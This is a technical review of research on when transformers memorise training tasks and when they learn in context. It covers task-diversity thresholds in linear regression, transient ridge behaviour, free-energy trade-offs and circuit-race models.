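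They next put a contradictory statement in the prompt, saying that the person lived in the invented city of Kjheergg, and asked where the person lived. The original model always answered "Kjheergg". After the extra training, the model gave that answer for four of the eight people, the memorised city for two, and a different invented name for the other two.

New facts in the weights can thus override information in the context, at least for questions about those facts. The experiment doesn't show that the model became worse at using context in general. When the prompt named Toronto instead of an invented city, the model almost always followed it.

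## The number of training tasks at which a transformer stops memorising

Researchers can also test when a transformer memorises by varying task diversity, the number of different tasks in the training data. A transformer trained on only a few tasks learns to recognise them and fails on any others, but one trained on enough tasks learns a general method that also works on new ones. In some experiments the change is so steep that, with the same number of tasks, some networks memorise and others generalise depending on the random seed.

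### Two ways to solve a regression problem

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies this with linear regression. A task is a list w of D numbers. Each example has an input x, which is a list of D random numbers, and an answer y, which is w·x plus noise of variance σ². The transformer sees several examples of one task and predicts the answer for the next input, so it has to estimate w from the context. The experimenters draw M tasks from a normal distribution before training. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks, with new inputs and new noise.

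They compared the transformer with two standard estimates of w. Ridge regression allows for any w from the normal distribution:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their answers and I is the identity matrix. The discrete estimator, known as dMMSE, allows only for the training tasks w₁ to w_M and averages them:

w = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to e^(−Eᵢ/(2σ²)).

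Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i would give on the examples, and the shares pᵢ add up to one.

For a small example, let each task be a single slope, with training tasks of slope 1 and −1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Examples (x, y) | True slope | Ridge regression | Discrete estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6) | 1 (training task) | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0.4) and (2, 0.8) | 0.4 (new task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |

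The discrete estimator identifies the training task from one noisy example, while ridge regression gets only halfway to the true slope. On the new task, ridge regression comes close to the true slope, but the discrete estimator gives the slope of the nearest training task.

On the training tasks, the discrete estimator has the lowest possible average loss. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as the number of tasks, M, grows but never disappears. A transformer that still uses ridge regression at finite M may therefore be in a metastable state, lack the capacity to memorise the tasks, or need more training.

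### The threshold in linear regression

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on linear regression tasks with eight weights each, giving it up to 16 examples in context. When they trained it on no more than about 64 tasks, its loss matched that of the discrete estimator. With more tasks, its loss moved smoothly towards that of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then made the batches two and four times larger, so the transformer saw more sequences per task. The extra data made its predictions less like ridge regression just below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold. They infer that with unlimited data per task, the smooth change would become a sharp transition.

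The argument resembles a comparison of system sizes, except that the amount of training grows instead. The threshold is therefore the number of tasks at which the effect of further training reverses, and a network might move toward ridge regression for a long time before moving away from it.

To check this, they trained a smaller transformer, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. The threshold didn't move. When the number of tasks, M, was 1,024 or less, the network came closest to ridge regression after a time roughly proportional to M^0.47, then moved away. At that rate, four times as many tasks should only about double the time, but with more than 1,024 tasks the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. This makes insufficient training a less likely explanation, although the learning rate fell during the second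 half of each run, which would have slowed any late move away from ridge regression.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general solution. In one of its experiments, a transformer predicts balls drawn from an urn, and each urn has its own mix of ball types. Even with many urns, the transformer's predictions slowly drift towards memorisation.

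In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, while widening the larger one had no effect. For tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, or about 2,048 tasks per dimension. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), which analyses a simplified transformer, also measures task diversity by the number of tasks per dimension.

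Raventós and colleagues looked for a barrier between two networks, one trained on M tasks and the other on an unlimited supply, by measuring the training loss along a straight line between their weights. For large M, both networks lay in the same region of low loss, but for M below 8,192 a large barrier separated them. However, a curved path might avoid the barrier. The two networks had also trained on different data, so the result doesn't establish that both would be stable on the same data.

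### Ridge regression as a temporary stage

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed training more closely. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on 1 to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. Those trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the discrete estimator, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between.

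Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and later specialised in their training tasks, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge", though Panwar and colleagues had observed it earlier. It resembles the fading of in-context learning in classification.

To compare the paths, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and found the two directions in which these predictions varied most. One corresponded roughly to the difference between ridge regression and the discrete estimator. With few tasks, the networks went straight to the discrete estimator. As the number of tasks increased, their paths bent further towards ridge regression on the way.

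The gradual bending and the intermediate end points suggest a smooth change, because networks shouldn't settle partway if the transition is discontinuous. But the networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks may still have been changing when training stopped.

### A trade between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with an idea from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian calculation gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, which depends on how well those weights fit n training examples. The total probability of the region around a solution is approximately proportional to e^(−F), where

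F = nL + λ ln n

is the free energy of the region. L is the loss of the solution, and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity.

The coefficient describes how much freedom the weights have near a solution. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, gives the usual definition. For small ε, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss is approximately

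V(ε) = cε^λ(−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m a positive whole number. If a network has a single weight w and the loss is w², the weight can lie anywhere between −√ε and √ε. The volume is then 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A flatter minimum has a lower coefficient and counts as simpler.

Suppose that the loss of ridge regression is 0.01 higher than that of the discrete estimator, but its coefficient is 20 lower. At n = 1,000, ridge regression gains 138 from its lower complexity and loses only 10 from its higher loss, so it is much more probable. The discrete estimator becomes more probable at about n = 19,800, or at about n = 42,600 if the difference in loss is only 0.005. More tasks should make ridge regression last longer, because they reduce the difference in loss and make memorisation more complex.

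Carroll and colleagues confirmed that the difference in loss shrinks with more tasks. To estimate the coefficient, they moved the weights of trained networks randomly around their final values and measured the average rise in loss. In networks that had memorised their tasks, the coefficient increased with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. Above 32 tasks it stopped rising, perhaps because those networks only partly implement the discrete estimator.

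The idea that this trade-off governs training is still a conjecture. Gradient descent follows a single path instead of taking all possible weights into account, and n is the number of examples in a calculation, not the number of training steps. Carroll and colleagues also assume that smaller terms in the free energy cancel. Lakkapragada tested whether changes in free energy predict how long a transition takes, and found only a weak relation among 168 networks that grokked addition modulo 53. In a second small model, the direction of the relation depended on the method used to identify transitions.

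The formula also predicts that networks trained on any finite number of tasks eventually depart from ridge regression, but those trained on 362 or more stayed close to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have had too little capacity, trained too briefly or lost the ability to change. Storage alone is unlikely to be the limit, because 362 tasks contain only 2,896 numbers, but using the stored tasks to make predictions could be harder.

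*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* develops a similar trade-off into a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs. It treats them as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After N training steps, the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights is

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is its additional complexity, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. With three fitted constants, the formula closely matched the behaviour of transformers trained on regression, classification and the urn task.

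In this formula, the boundary between memorising and generalising is a crossover, because η changes smoothly with the number of tasks. The boundary moves to larger numbers of tasks as training continues. The time until memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, which could make a moving boundary look like a fixed threshold. However, each transformer was trained from scratch on a fixed set of tasks, so the formula's good fit doesn't rule out hysteresis.

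### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race in their classification network between an attention head that uses the context and a subnetwork that memorises K items. They assume that these two circuits work independently and that their outputs add up. The circuits still affect each other's training, because once the subnetwork answers most items correctly, little error remains for the head to learn from.

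Let c be the average probability that the subnetwork gives to the wrong one of the two labels. It starts at about 1/2 and falls as the subnetwork memorises. With N labelled items in the context, the head's output strength w and matching strength β initially grow at the rates

dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N)we^β,

where c₂ lies between 0 and 1. Each strength helps the other to grow, so the head forms abruptly after a plateau. If the subnetwork memorises nothing and w starts at zero, this takes about

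T = N√(2π)e^(−β₀),

where β₀ is the small starting value of β. Memorisation slows the head down, and the total learning time available to it is the integral of 2c over the whole of training. The head forms only if this total exceeds T.

In separate experiments on the subnetwork, Nguyen and Reddy found that the available time grows as K^0.7, so doubling the number of items increases it by about 62%. Since T is proportional to N, the threshold number of items should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The exponent they measured in the full network was 1.41, which supports the theory well. The available time was finite at every size they tested, from 500 to 50,000 items, so the subnetwork could eventually memorise all the items. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain the threshold in these networks.

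### Two groups of outcomes near the threshold

Small differences at the start can determine whether the head forms. Suppose the context has 100 items and c = ½e^(−t/250), which makes the available learning time 250 units. If β₀ is 0.1, the head needs 227 units and forms at about t = 590, but if β₀ is 0, it needs 251 and never forms.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks from different random seeds on 9,666 items, close to the threshold. Most either learned to use the context fairly early or still hadn't when the runs ended at about 450,000 steps.

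These outcomes satisfy the bimodality flag, but the race can produce them without two stable states. When the subnetwork removes the training error first, the head stops growing because there is no error left to learn from. No barrier holds the head in place. If a disturbance strengthened it slightly, only weight decay would return it to its old value, and weight decay was negligible in these experiments (10⁻¹⁰).

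In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a similar split in another task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can memorise the chains and identify which one produced a sequence. It can also use an induction head to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself, which works on new chains too. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed the head early, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

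Changing how quickly the network learned either circuit moved this threshold. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the first-layer attention that the induction head needs, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. Slowing the attention changes how the weights move but not the loss at any given weights, so the threshold can't be the point at which one solution's loss falls below the other's, as it would be in a first-order transition. The network could still have two stable states, because learning speeds can also determine which one it reaches.

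Longer training provides a better test. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, networks first generalised and later began to memorise. Gibson and colleagues dated the start of memorisation to when the training loss fell below the lowest value possible without it. If the seeds that formed the head with 94 chains also begin to memorise later, both groups are moving towards memorisation, and the two peaks reflect different routes to the same end state. They timed the start of memorisation with only four seeds at each number of chains, so they haven't shown that the two groups merge.

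The upper threshold seems to have a different cause. The time until networks begin to memorise grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², which implies that they never memorise when there are more than 7,000 chains. The share of chains they eventually memorise falls steadily as K increases, and a straight line through the values reaches zero at about K = 5,000. A gradual decline to zero would fit a continuous transition better than a jump.

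Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified memorising network, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the threshold to about a tenth. The estimates of 5,000 and 7,000 are both extrapolations, so networks above the threshold might still memorise after much longer training.

### Changing the number of tasks during training

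In the main experiments of these papers, the set of tasks stays fixed during each run, except in runs with an unlimited supply of tasks. A test for bistability, like the one for grokking, could start from the two groups of seeds near the threshold. It would need to be repeated at several strengths of weight decay, because without weight decay the groups could stay apart on a flat surface, as in linear regression, and weight decay on the attention head can itself create a second stable state.

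Adding tasks mid-run to networks that had memorised, then later removing the same tasks, would distinguish the explanations more directly. In the race model without weight decay, new tasks bring back some error, so the head resumes growing from where it stopped. In the example with β₀ = 0, the head was less than one unit of learning time from forming, so a few new tasks might be enough to complete it. If a barrier separates two stable states, even networks in which the head had almost formed should keep memorising after a few tasks are added, and the full sweep of adding and removing tasks should show hysteresis.
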